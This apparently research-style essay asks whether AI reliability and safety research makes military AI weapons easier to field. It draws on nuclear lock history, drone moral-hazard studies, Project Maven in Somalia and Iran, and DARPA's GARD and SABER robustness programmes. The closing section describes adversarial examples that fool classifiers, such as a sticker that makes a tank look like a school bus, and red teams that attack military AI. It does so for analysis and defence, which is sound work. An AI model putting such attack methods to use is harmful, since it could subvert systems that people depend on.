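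The Joint Chiefs saw no need for locks. They considered the weapons in Europe safe enough, given military requirements, and argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. After reading one of their papers in July 1961, John Pender of the State Department felt that units in a conflict would use their weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president. Pender also had doubts about locks, according to the archival summaries in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020). He thought a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, though it would probably remove the main motive for doing so. To placate the military, officials changed the device's original name, "prescribed action link", to one that sounded less restrictive.

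President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what was technically possible. Wiesner's reply of 29 May 1962, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), lists four aims a lock might serve.

| Aim | Wiesner's assessment |
|---|---|
| Stop a single deranged person | Existing measures already did part of this, and the lock would probably be decisive |
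| Meet the legal and political requirements of US control | Outside the review |
| Prevent unauthorised use by US or allied forces in a crisis or in combat | The lock would certainly deter it |
| Make a seized weapon useless | Not fully possible unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tampered with it |

Wiesner also answered the military's objections. He argued that the device was simple enough not to reduce the weapons' "inherent reliability". Any level of command could hold the number, so in an emergency Washington could give it to the American custodian in the field. That would restore the readiness that units already had, but also the old dependence on the custodian.

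The cheapest of the memo's five programmes, at $2.9 million, would have put locks on the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and on bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The most expensive would cover American as well as allied forces under NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers, for $23.4 million by August 1964. Kennedy chose the most expensive on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 160. The Joint Committee, which had originally wanted the locks, now worried that the government would install them on every weapon before anyone had experience operating them. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of almost everything else.

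### Warheads first, locks later

The best evidence that the locks enabled deployment is a pause in warhead deliveries to Europe. The United States sent no substantial new batch for more than a year after Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped the deliveries until plans to install the locks "were in the works". On this account, the prospect of better control helped release about 1,000 warheads for delivery.

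Locks may not fully explain why the United States agreed to send more nuclear warheads to Europe. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records officials telling the committee on 1 May 1962 that about 500 warheads had been in Europe before the pause, and that Kennedy had now agreed to send roughly 1,000 more for allied forces. Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric gave political and military reasons. The United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles that needed nuclear warheads, and allied troops faced Soviet forces that had such weapons. Gilpatric conceded that selling the launchers first had been the wrong order.

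One of Kennedy's conditions for the deliveries was that the locks should get top priority. But when the committee's chairman asked about them, Gilpatric said they would not be installed before the warheads went out. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC, thought work on the Jupiters could start later that summer and might last until the autumn of 1963. Other weapons would have to come later. LBJ Library's *NSAM # 143* (1962) dates the order on nuclear weapons for NATO forces to 10 April, almost two months before Kennedy ordered the locks.

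The promise of locks may have made the deliveries easier for Kennedy to approve, even before the locks existed. But if he had thought the weapons too dangerous to send without locks, he could have waited for them. The Defense Department had also pointed to other improvements in protection, which were already in place. And nobody in the briefing mentioned withdrawing the 500 warheads that had been in Europe without locks. Judging by the documents, the locks more likely made an existing policy safer, and perhaps helped it resume sooner, than kept it from ending.

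Refusing the warheads might not have left Europe with fewer nuclear weapons either. Bundy told the committee that NATO had to keep a single nuclear position or risk breaking up into national nuclear forces. Senator Henry Jackson thought that the deliveries amounted to proliferation and would make it harder to get the Soviet Union to agree not to arm its own allies. At a NATO meeting in Athens a few days later, the US defence secretary acknowledged the allies' interest in keeping American warheads in Europe and recalled Kennedy's pledge to go on supplying them, as quoted in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster*. In the same speech, he warned that even a very limited use of nuclear weapons was unlikely to succeed.

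Some of Kennedy's other conditions restricted deployment. Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being, and no aircraft on quick-reaction alert, American or allied, would carry two-stage weapons, the type that includes hydrogen bombs. If officials later lifted these limits because the locks had arrived, that would be a case of control leading to wider deployment. The briefing took place before any lock was in service, so it isn't evidence either way.

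Outside the NATO programme, the United States deployed nuclear missiles without locks. The Air Force began putting Minuteman missiles on alert in the United States in October 1962. Ten months later, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) still deferred a decision on locks for them until a feasibility report was ready. American submarines patrolled with nuclear missiles throughout the Cold War without PALs, although several officers had to cooperate to launch. The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey had first priority for locks, but the United States removed them in 1963, after they had become part of the bargaining over the Cuban missile crisis. The number of American warheads in Europe rose to about 7,300 in 1971 and then fell to about 100 by the early 2020s, while the locks improved. Strategy and diplomacy evidently influenced these numbers much more than the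 locks did.

### Whether to help new nuclear states

The same question arose about other countries' weapons. The United States had helped Britain, France and the Soviet Union make their arsenals safer, and when new states acquired the bomb, some Americans wanted to help them too. Opponents feared that a state with good locks would feel safe enough to assemble its weapons and spread them among its bases, a form of risk compensation.

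Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, argued that the United States should help some new nuclear states make their weapons safer. The four were American officers on fellowships at Harvard, and they proposed this only for states that already had nuclear weapons and against which other policies had failed. They argued that these states could learn from American near-disasters instead of repeating them. In one, an aircraft crash in North Carolina set off, by their count, five of the six devices required for a nuclear explosion. They also hoped that help would give Washington influence it could later use to shrink the new arsenal. They acknowledged that critics would accuse them of encouraging proliferation, breaking treaties and giving away secrets, but said the United States had overcome all these problems before.

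Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, became the main case. In October 1999 its army overthrew the government. The next month, the Carnegie Endowment (1999) warned that political chaos there could lead to a catastrophic nuclear accident, and criticised the United States for failing to apply its own Cold War prudence to new nuclear powers. Theft remains a concern. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal is Becoming More Vulnerable* argues that al-Qaeda has nuclear ambitions and is working more closely with the Pakistani Taliban, which can give it local access.

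### A model of when to assist

*Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) uses formal models to compare three US responses to a state that is building a bomb. The United States can condemn the state and keep denying it materials in the hope that it gives up, attack before the weapons are ready, or stop trying to keep the state non-nuclear and help make its arsenal safe. The paper starts from a side effect of the first response, which is that states that defy the restrictions are more likely to end up with unsafe weapons.

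Which response is best depends on three conditions in the models:

- **American preferences.** The United States may be a "purist" or a "pragmatist" about proliferation. A purist presumably objects to any new arsenal, while a pragmatist would rather have a safe one than a dangerous one.
- **The type of state.** What matters is its size, how friendly it is to the United States and how much risk it tolerates.
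- **The phase it has reached.** It may not yet have a weapon, may have weapons but not have deployed them, may be deploying them or may have finished.

Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a special case. They model this case as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what type of opponent it faces and draws conclusions from the other's moves. Such a game can have several equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. North Korea prefers the equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, whatever its type, and the United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys, whatever its type. Each therefore tries to push the other towards the outcome it prefers.

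A made-up example, simpler than their models, shows why the phase matters. Suppose a state's chance of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion over a decade is 1 in 1,000 if it keeps its weapons in pieces, 20 in 1,000 if it assembles them without locks and 5 in 1,000 if it assembles them with locks. If its weapons are already assembled, adding locks cuts the risk by three quarters. If it would have kept them in pieces and assembles them only because it has locks, the risk is five times higher.

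Usually nobody knows whether a state would assemble its weapons without locks. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it would, giving it locks lowers the expected risk unless they raise that chance above about 48 per cent. If the initial chance is only 1 per cent, locks increase the expected risk once they raise that chance above about 5 per cent. Help is therefore much more likely to reduce the risk if it comes late, when the state is already more likely to assemble its weapons. These figures leave out deliberate use, which is also easier with assembled weapons. The Pakistani think tank CISS (2026) estimates that a state can launch assembled weapons within minutes or hours, but needs days or weeks if it stores the warheads in pieces.

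### What the United States did in Pakistan

David Sanger and William Broad of *The New York Times*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), reported that the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan the locks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but decided that the law did not allow it. They also reported that Pakistani officials suspected American hardware might hide a switch for disabling their weapons. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other security help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. Pakistan reportedly uses its own, less sophisticated controls. In *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, Lewis (2010) credited American aid with helping to make the arsenal largely safe and secure, but only "during peacetime". In a crisis, an army may want to move its weapons out of their guarded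 stores.

There is no clear sign that Pakistan responded to this help by deploying its weapons, as some had feared. CISS still lists Pakistan as storing its warheads in pieces, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, though this is a Pakistani view of a secret arsenal and deserves some caution. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen and Korda, 2025) estimates that the country has meanwhile built up a stockpile of about 170 warheads, but this growth does not show that the warheads are assembled. More importantly, guards and detectors protect weapons in storage, whereas locks are most useful once weapons have left it. The American programme therefore did not test whether locks would have encouraged Pakistan to deploy.

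CISS says that India now keeps part of its arsenal mated to its delivery vehicles, especially on land and at sea. India has done this even though the United States is not known to have given it locks, which suggests that withholding them does not guarantee that a state will keep its weapons disassembled.

### How far the parallel holds

A PAL limits who can use a weapon but doesn't make it more accurate or powerful. Wiesner could promise the military only that a bomb with a lock would be no less reliable. More reliable software, however, also makes a drone hit more of its intended targets, which gives commanders a new reason to use it. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to research on reliability and robustness, and probably understates how much that research would increase use.

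Even on controllability, the comparison between nuclear locks and military AI is loose. A locked bomb stays inert until someone with authority acts, while an autonomous drone in flight goes on attacking unless someone stops it. A closer equivalent would be an AI weapon that stayed disabled until a senior officer sent a code. Such a lock would protect against thieves and disobedient soldiers, but it would not prevent the officer from misusing the weapon.

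Leaders also have reasons not to use nuclear weapons that mostly don't apply to drones. They fear retaliation and the judgement of other countries, and one detonation could kill more people than years of drone strikes. In *Stability Under Pressure*, Akhtar (2026) argues that deterrence prevented a general war in recent fighting between India and Pakistan and kept nuclear weapons in the background, though it did not stop either side from using conventional force. Because these restraints remain, a lock could remove much of the fear of unauthorised use and still have little effect on whether leaders fire. A cheap drone with no crew aboard faces fewer restraints, so removing one could have more effect on whether it is used.

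The same history can also support the counter-argument, because it suggests that fear of losing control is not enough to keep a weapon out of service. That fear did not keep hydrogen bombs off foreign airfields. American officials left about 500 warheads in place without locks and sent more before the locks were ready, because they thought the alliance needed them.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union on PALs as a reason the United States might want to make a rival's AI safer. It also warns that technical help could advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that sharing risk-management protocols or incident reports may be safer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing complex nuclear safety technology takes close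 technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The same problem could affect proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". An engineer can describe the principle of a coded lock without explaining how to build a better bomb, but it may be much harder to explain how to make a targeting model dependable without also helping to improve its performance.

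## Have more precise and remote weapons led to more use of force?

Armed drones and guided bombs are a closer parallel to AI weapons than nuclear bombs are. They made attacks more accurate, and armed forces have used them in many wars. Their record therefore helps test the last step of the argument, the claim that the added use does more harm than the added reliability prevents. Critics made a similar argument about drones in 2012, saying that leaders would be tempted to kill more often with a weapon that kills accurately and puts no pilot in danger.

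### The moral hazard argument

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences, as when a driver with full insurance parks carelessly. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied the idea to drones in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a July 2012 essay in *The New York Times*. They begin with Gyges, a shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible, then seduces the queen and seizes the throne because nobody can stop him. Drones give a president similar freedom. The president loses no soldiers in a drone strike, so voters have less reason to object, and the president may order attacks that would not have justified risking a pilot's life. Kaag and Kreps wrote that being able to strike without losing troops "does not imply that we ought to".

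Foreign Policy In Focus quotes an argument that weapons' accuracy may allow policymakers to "become lax in their moral decision-making" about whom to target. A missile can hit one car in a convoy, but "terrorist" and "contingent threat" are still vague terms for choosing targets. Similarly, targeting software could find everyone who fits a bad definition.

In Trammell's model of risk compensation, a disaster harms the army that caused it, so the army limits its ambition. Under moral hazard, the victims are mostly foreigners, so the army has less reason for restraint.

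The peace researcher David Cortright wrote in a 2012 debate that anything that makes war look easier or cheaper is "deeply troubling". Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh of Brookings replied that drones promise "unprecedented levels of humanitarian protection of civilians". They thought Cortright objected to drones chiefly because they make military force effective. Cortright answered in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012) that he did not object to keeping troops safe, but worried that drones might weaken the moral and political constraints on using force at all.

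Wittes and Singh were comparing drone strikes with attacks by cruder weapons, while Cortright was comparing them with no attack at all. Each comparison fits some strikes. In a war already under way, a drone may replace artillery that would have flattened a street, but in a country where the United States would not otherwise fight, a drone strike is an additional use of force.

Another reply is that drones add little to a temptation that aircraft created long ago. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* observes that many alarming criticisms of remotely piloted aircraft are criticisms of war in general, and often of air war. A crewed bomber also runs little risk over a country without air defences, but its crew can crash and be captured, which presidents have reason to fear. Some people who did not oppose war also saw a danger in drones. In 2014 a Stimson Center task force co-chaired by John Abizaid,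 a retired general who had led US Central Command, warned that killing with drones could put the country on a "slippery slope" into perpetual war. Friedman (2014), who helped make that argument, complained in *Drones Risk Putting US on 'Slippery Slope' to Perpetual War* that people often misstated it.

As Bogosian noted, remotely controlled vehicles already reduce the risk to soldiers, so much of the moral hazard argument applies to weapons without AI. Better software could increase the hazard by making attacks look less harmful to civilians and letting machines replace more soldiers.

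### How many extra strikes is better accuracy worth?

Suppose a force makes 100 strikes a year with a 10 per cent error rate, and researchers halve that rate. Wrongful strikes fall from ten to five a year, but they return to ten if the force makes 200 strikes a year.

The table also counts the civilians killed or saved by strikes on the right target. The figures are based on an assumed average of four civilians killed per wrongful strike. The last column shows how many strikes it would take for the force to kill as many civilians as it did before its error rate was halved.

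| Net civilian deaths per correct strike | Deaths from 100 strikes at 10 per cent error | Deaths per strike at 5 per cent error | Break-even number of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 0.39 | 149 |
| 1 | 130 | 1.15 | 113 |
| −0.2 | 22 | 0.01 | 2,200 |

If a correct strike kills one bystander on average, an increase of only 13 per cent in the number of strikes would cancel the benefit of halving the force's errors. In the last row, every five correct strikes save one civilian on balance, perhaps by killing someone who would have bombed a market. The force could then make 22 times as many strikes before civilians were worse off.

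The effect of a successful strike therefore matters more here than the error rate. People who order strikes generally believe the last row describes their situation, while their critics believe the third row does. Evidence rarely settles this disagreement, because nobody can observe the attacks that a target would have carried out if he had lived. The table also leaves out the deaths of intended targets, which are harm too if the force had no good reason to kill them. And it treats every added strike as a new attack. If some of them replace artillery fire, the force can make more strikes before the gain disappears.

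### Do drones make people readier to support force?

Ordinary polls measure whether people approve of drone strikes but reveal little about why. In a guest post for The American Prospect, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh described an experiment comparing three possible reasons for support, which were reluctance to lose American troops, the chance of success, and concern for foreign civilians. Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online, a convenience sample that did not represent the whole population, and randomly assigned each of them a hypothetical news story about planned strikes on terrorists. Drones reduce the risk to American troops because nobody is on board, while better targeting software would mainly affect the chance of success and the risk to civilians.

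Walsh and Marcus Schulzke later addressed the question more directly. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a report for the US Army War College, they asked whether reducing the cost of conflict encourages war. Their experiments compared reactions to drone strikes with reactions to attacks by ground troops. They reported fuller experiments in the book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), and found that Americans were more willing to support sending drones than ground troops.

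In that comparison, people who read about a drone strike may have pictured a different kind of conflict from those who read about ground troops, because leaders may choose drones when troops would be in unusual danger. Other researchers repeated the design in three survey experiments, but told respondents that the choice between drones and troops had depended on the weather. Support for military action then did not differ between the two. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from what people assumed about the conflict.

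European results also fit the moral hazard argument poorly. In four surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, as Americans do. Moral arguments against drones lowered that support, but information about the reduced danger to service members made no significant difference, although the moral hazard argument treats that protection as the main attraction of drones. Perhaps respondents already knew that drones carry no crew.

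Voters may strongly prefer drones to soldiers and still prefer no attack to either, so that preference would not prove that drones lead to more force. The voters who matter for the moral hazard argument are those who would reject an attack by soldiers but accept the same attack by drone. Their leaders matter even more, and the evidence about leaders supports the argument better. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites research that found US presidents and national security officials more likely to support deploying drones than crewed aircraft.

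### What happens after an enemy shoots one down

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, accepts that drones may make states send aircraft out more often. His experiment examined how a state reacts when it loses an aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a cell of American planners and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan (a US ally) and its neighbour Katunia.

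In every game, Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams suggested measures such as a diplomatic protest, a complaint at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. One threatened to strike if Katunia did it again. Two of the three crew teams wanted to punish Katunia, a desire no drone team expressed. Two of the three had also discussed the risk of unwanted escalation, so fear of escalation does not explain the difference.

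The result is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven games. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three whose games involved a dead crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment on military officers also supported the finding.

Real incidents also fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board.

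Drones may thus cause more incidents and make each one less dangerous. Suppose a state that switches to drones loses three aircraft a year instead of one, but the chance that it retaliates with strikes falls from 60 per cent per loss to 10 per cent. The expected number of retaliatory strikes then falls from 0.6 to 0.3 a year.

The players were military advisers, and elected leaders might worry more about voters. Lin-Greenberg also expects patience to run out if losses mount. The main limit in applying the game to autonomous weapons is that its drone was unarmed and did no harm, and the side that lost it decided how to respond. If an autonomous drone wrongly attacked a foreign patrol and killed soldiers, the soldiers' own side would decide whether to escalate.

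### Strike numbers and who sets them

American strikes became more common as armed drones spread, but their number has also varied with each president's policies. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, Barack Obama oversaw 563 strikes, most of them by drone, with more in his first year than in George W. Bush's entire presidency. In Somalia, Common Dreams reports 48 American airstrikes in Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Trump then broke his own annual record in his second term.

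Drone strikes fell sharply under Biden, although drones and their software had presumably not got worse since 2019. This counts against the third link of the worry, that no other restraint replaces unreliability. But the restraint depended on the president and ended when the next one took office.

Somalia is also the best-documented place to look for an effect of AI. In December 2017 the US military introduced computer vision from Project Maven, its programme for finding targets with AI, at an airbase there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars based partly on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

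| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike for the other 19. For total deaths to stay at 25, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent.

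These figures do not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration also loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Those changes could account for the whole increase.

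The software was not very reliable either. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected less than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, since developers had trained them on thousands of hours of footage from there. But Somalia seems to fit the counter-argument better, that a force will use immature software anyway. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called the country "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high." Unreliability apparently deterred the military less where it expected mistakes to carry less risk for itself.

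### Problems of counting

All of these numbers depend on who is counting and what they count. If the 63 strikes in 2019 were the most in any year, there can hardly have been more than about 126 in the two years after Maven's arrival, yet Airwars lists 153. Airwars includes alleged strikes that the military has not declared.

The gap is wider for civilian deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007, whereas the military admits to five. The Guardian (2026) found that one strike, on the town of Jamaame, killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. The United States did not admit to any of these deaths. Assessments of American precision based on official totals can also change greatly within a month. In August 2026, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026)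 reported that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for those deaths, which occurred in Yemen the year before.

Finding out which strikes involved AI is even harder. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to find them. One strike that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When investigators asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the technology officer's remark covered this strike, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Unless the military records where it uses AI, nobody can compare the error rates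 of strikes with and without it.

A low error rate can also hide harm that results from correct detections. During the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed the leader of Islamic State, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the men would have been safer if it had not.

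### AI targeting in Operation Epic Fury

The largest American test of AI-assisted targeting so far began on 28 February 2026 with Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Palantir built the system, which combines data from many sources, such as satellite images and radar. Claude, the language model in the system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

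Airwars found that in the first days of the campaign the attackers targeted far more sites than in any recent American or Israeli campaign. Iranian authorities said the bombing had killed more than 1,200 people by 10 March. Such attacks also took fewer people to prepare than before. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had said that a team of 20 people using Maven outperformed the 2,000 who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

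The military began using Maven while it was still less accurate than people. Its accuracy in identifying objects was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions, according to Pentagon data from 2024 reported by Air Force Times. The software has probably improved since then. But its appeal was speed, as Central Command's chief technology officer said in 2024. Improvements unrelated to reliability can therefore increase the use of military AI, so unreliability may not keep it out of war.

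Suggesting more targets leads to more strikes only if the force has the aircraft and missiles to attack them. Where planners used to be the bottleneck, faster software means more bombs in the first days, before diplomacy or public opinion can have an effect. There is no evidence that Maven influenced the decision to go to war, so the campaign is evidence about the pace of a war and does not test Cortright's claim about starting one.

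### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Klare puts the toll at more than 170, most of them pupils.

The error fairly clearly came from outdated intelligence. The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed new public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed its coding to Central Command, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry who spoke to The New York Times (2026). A March report by The Washington Post, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also found that the initial inquiry pointed to an American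 strike and an intelligence error.

The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but the note did not reach the main targeting database because the systems were not connected. CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the safeguard was working, but people were in too much of a hurry to follow it.

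Accounts differ on AI's role in the Minab school strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Officials familiar with the inquiry also told Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines were among the failures, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. They said the military mostly used AI to find moving or unknown targets, but the Minab compound was a fixed site it had known about for years.

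The accounts are compatible if Maven suggested an entry that people had wrongly left in the database. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Several accounts provide good evidence that the record was outdated. But the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so nobody outside it can say whether planners would have hit the school without Maven.

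Reliability in the narrow sense would not have saved the children, because a program that works perfectly will still send a missile to whatever its database lists as a barracks. Software that compared the old entry with recent images and detected a playground might have stopped the strike. The military chose roughly this remedy. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

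Supporters of the counter-argument can point to automatic checks as safety work that prevents accidents in a force that would be bombing anyway. The benefit depends on what planners do with the time the checks save. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If better checks persuade commanders to approve longer target lists with less review, some of that safety benefit will be lost.

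### Fewer deaths per war, but more wars?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that leaders who risk fewer soldiers will find it easier to start wars. Their argument would hold even if the weapons never hit a civilian target. To see what harm remains, they make what they call an optimistic assumption that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do.

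When a country sends machines against a much weaker one, the weaker side cannot put pressure on the invader by killing its soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. Between equally matched countries, the machines make small clashes easier to start, and some of those clashes may escalate. These problems get worse as the weapons become more capable, so better machine learning cannot solve them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to deliberately keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, so that war still puts some soldiers' lives at risk.

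As with the strikes, if machines cut the deaths in a typical war from 10,000 to 6,000, total deaths still rise once wars become more than about 1.67 times as frequent. No one has measured whether wars would become that much more frequent. The evidence from drones supports some steps of the argument, since officials do seem more willing to send them. But Lin-Greenberg's teams reacted more mildly to losing a machine, which suggests that clashes between equals may be easier to contain than Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear.

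Those who expect better weapons to reduce harm argue that some errors could be prevented without making attacks easier or more tempting. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analysed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how civilians were harmed and where AI might help. In one, a pilot mistook the location of civilians and friendly forces for that of a threat and attacked it. A program that compared the two locations and raised an alarm would have prevented those deaths, and it seems unlikely to have led to more strikes. Remote weapons also keep soldiers out of danger, which is a benefit in itself and lets operators wait when they are unsure whether a vehicle is a threat.

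A spokesperson for Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "deterrence, the avoidance of wars, and the protection of civilians". Palantir sells the system, but its motives don't affect whether the argument is sound. A country that can defend itself with dependable machines is harder to invade, so its enemies may not try. Deterrence works best with weapons that help a defender more than an attacker, such as short-range drones along a border. A long-range system that finds a thousand targets on the first day of a war also gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

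Both sides usually assume that soldiers' deaths turn the public against a war. Lin-Greenberg notes that some studies find people care more about a war's aims and its chances of success than about casualties. If those studies are right, keeping troops at risk would restrain leaders less than Simmons-Edler and colleagues hope. But reliable weapons would still make it easier to win public support for a war, because they make success more likely.

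## Which kinds of AI safety research make weapons easier to field?

The US government has ordered research into the properties that would make AI weapons easier to trust. Section 5(d) of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections". The order provides no separate funding for this research. It appears under the heading "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", among measures on hiring and training, so the White House evidently expects the research to lead to more use.

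In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the four properties mean in practice that an AI system should be secure, tested before deployment, constantly monitored and "severable the moment it goes wrong". Nguyen also takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent, a point the memorandum's definition leaves open.

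The second step in the worry is that AI safety research makes weapons more reliable. An order to do research does not establish this, because the research must also be applied to weapons. Some of it may also delay weapons or restrict what they can do.

### Two DARPA programmes

Safety research reaches weapons most clearly through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research that the armed forces may use later. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) developed defences against adversarial examples, such as a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. Earlier defences were brittle because researchers had focused on individual kinds of attack and tested the defences poorly, according to budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

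GARD therefore produced testing tools as well as defences. Armory, its test bed, lets researchers try a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the defence still works. It relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme as a way for academics to share their work. DARPA (2021) set out to make the library a standard for the field. In this case, research that began outside the military became part of a military programme with little change.

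In March 2024, as GARD was ending, the DARPA official Matt Turek said the agency had given some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which exists to speed up the adoption of AI. DARPA had also worked with researchers at Google and released tools openly, so carmakers and foreign armies can use them. Turek did not name a weapon that uses the defences, so GARD shows that robustness research reaches the US military, but not that it has put a weapon into service.

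A year later, DARPA wrote that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Researchers had tried most attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to find out how such attacks work in the field. Its 24-month plan is to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

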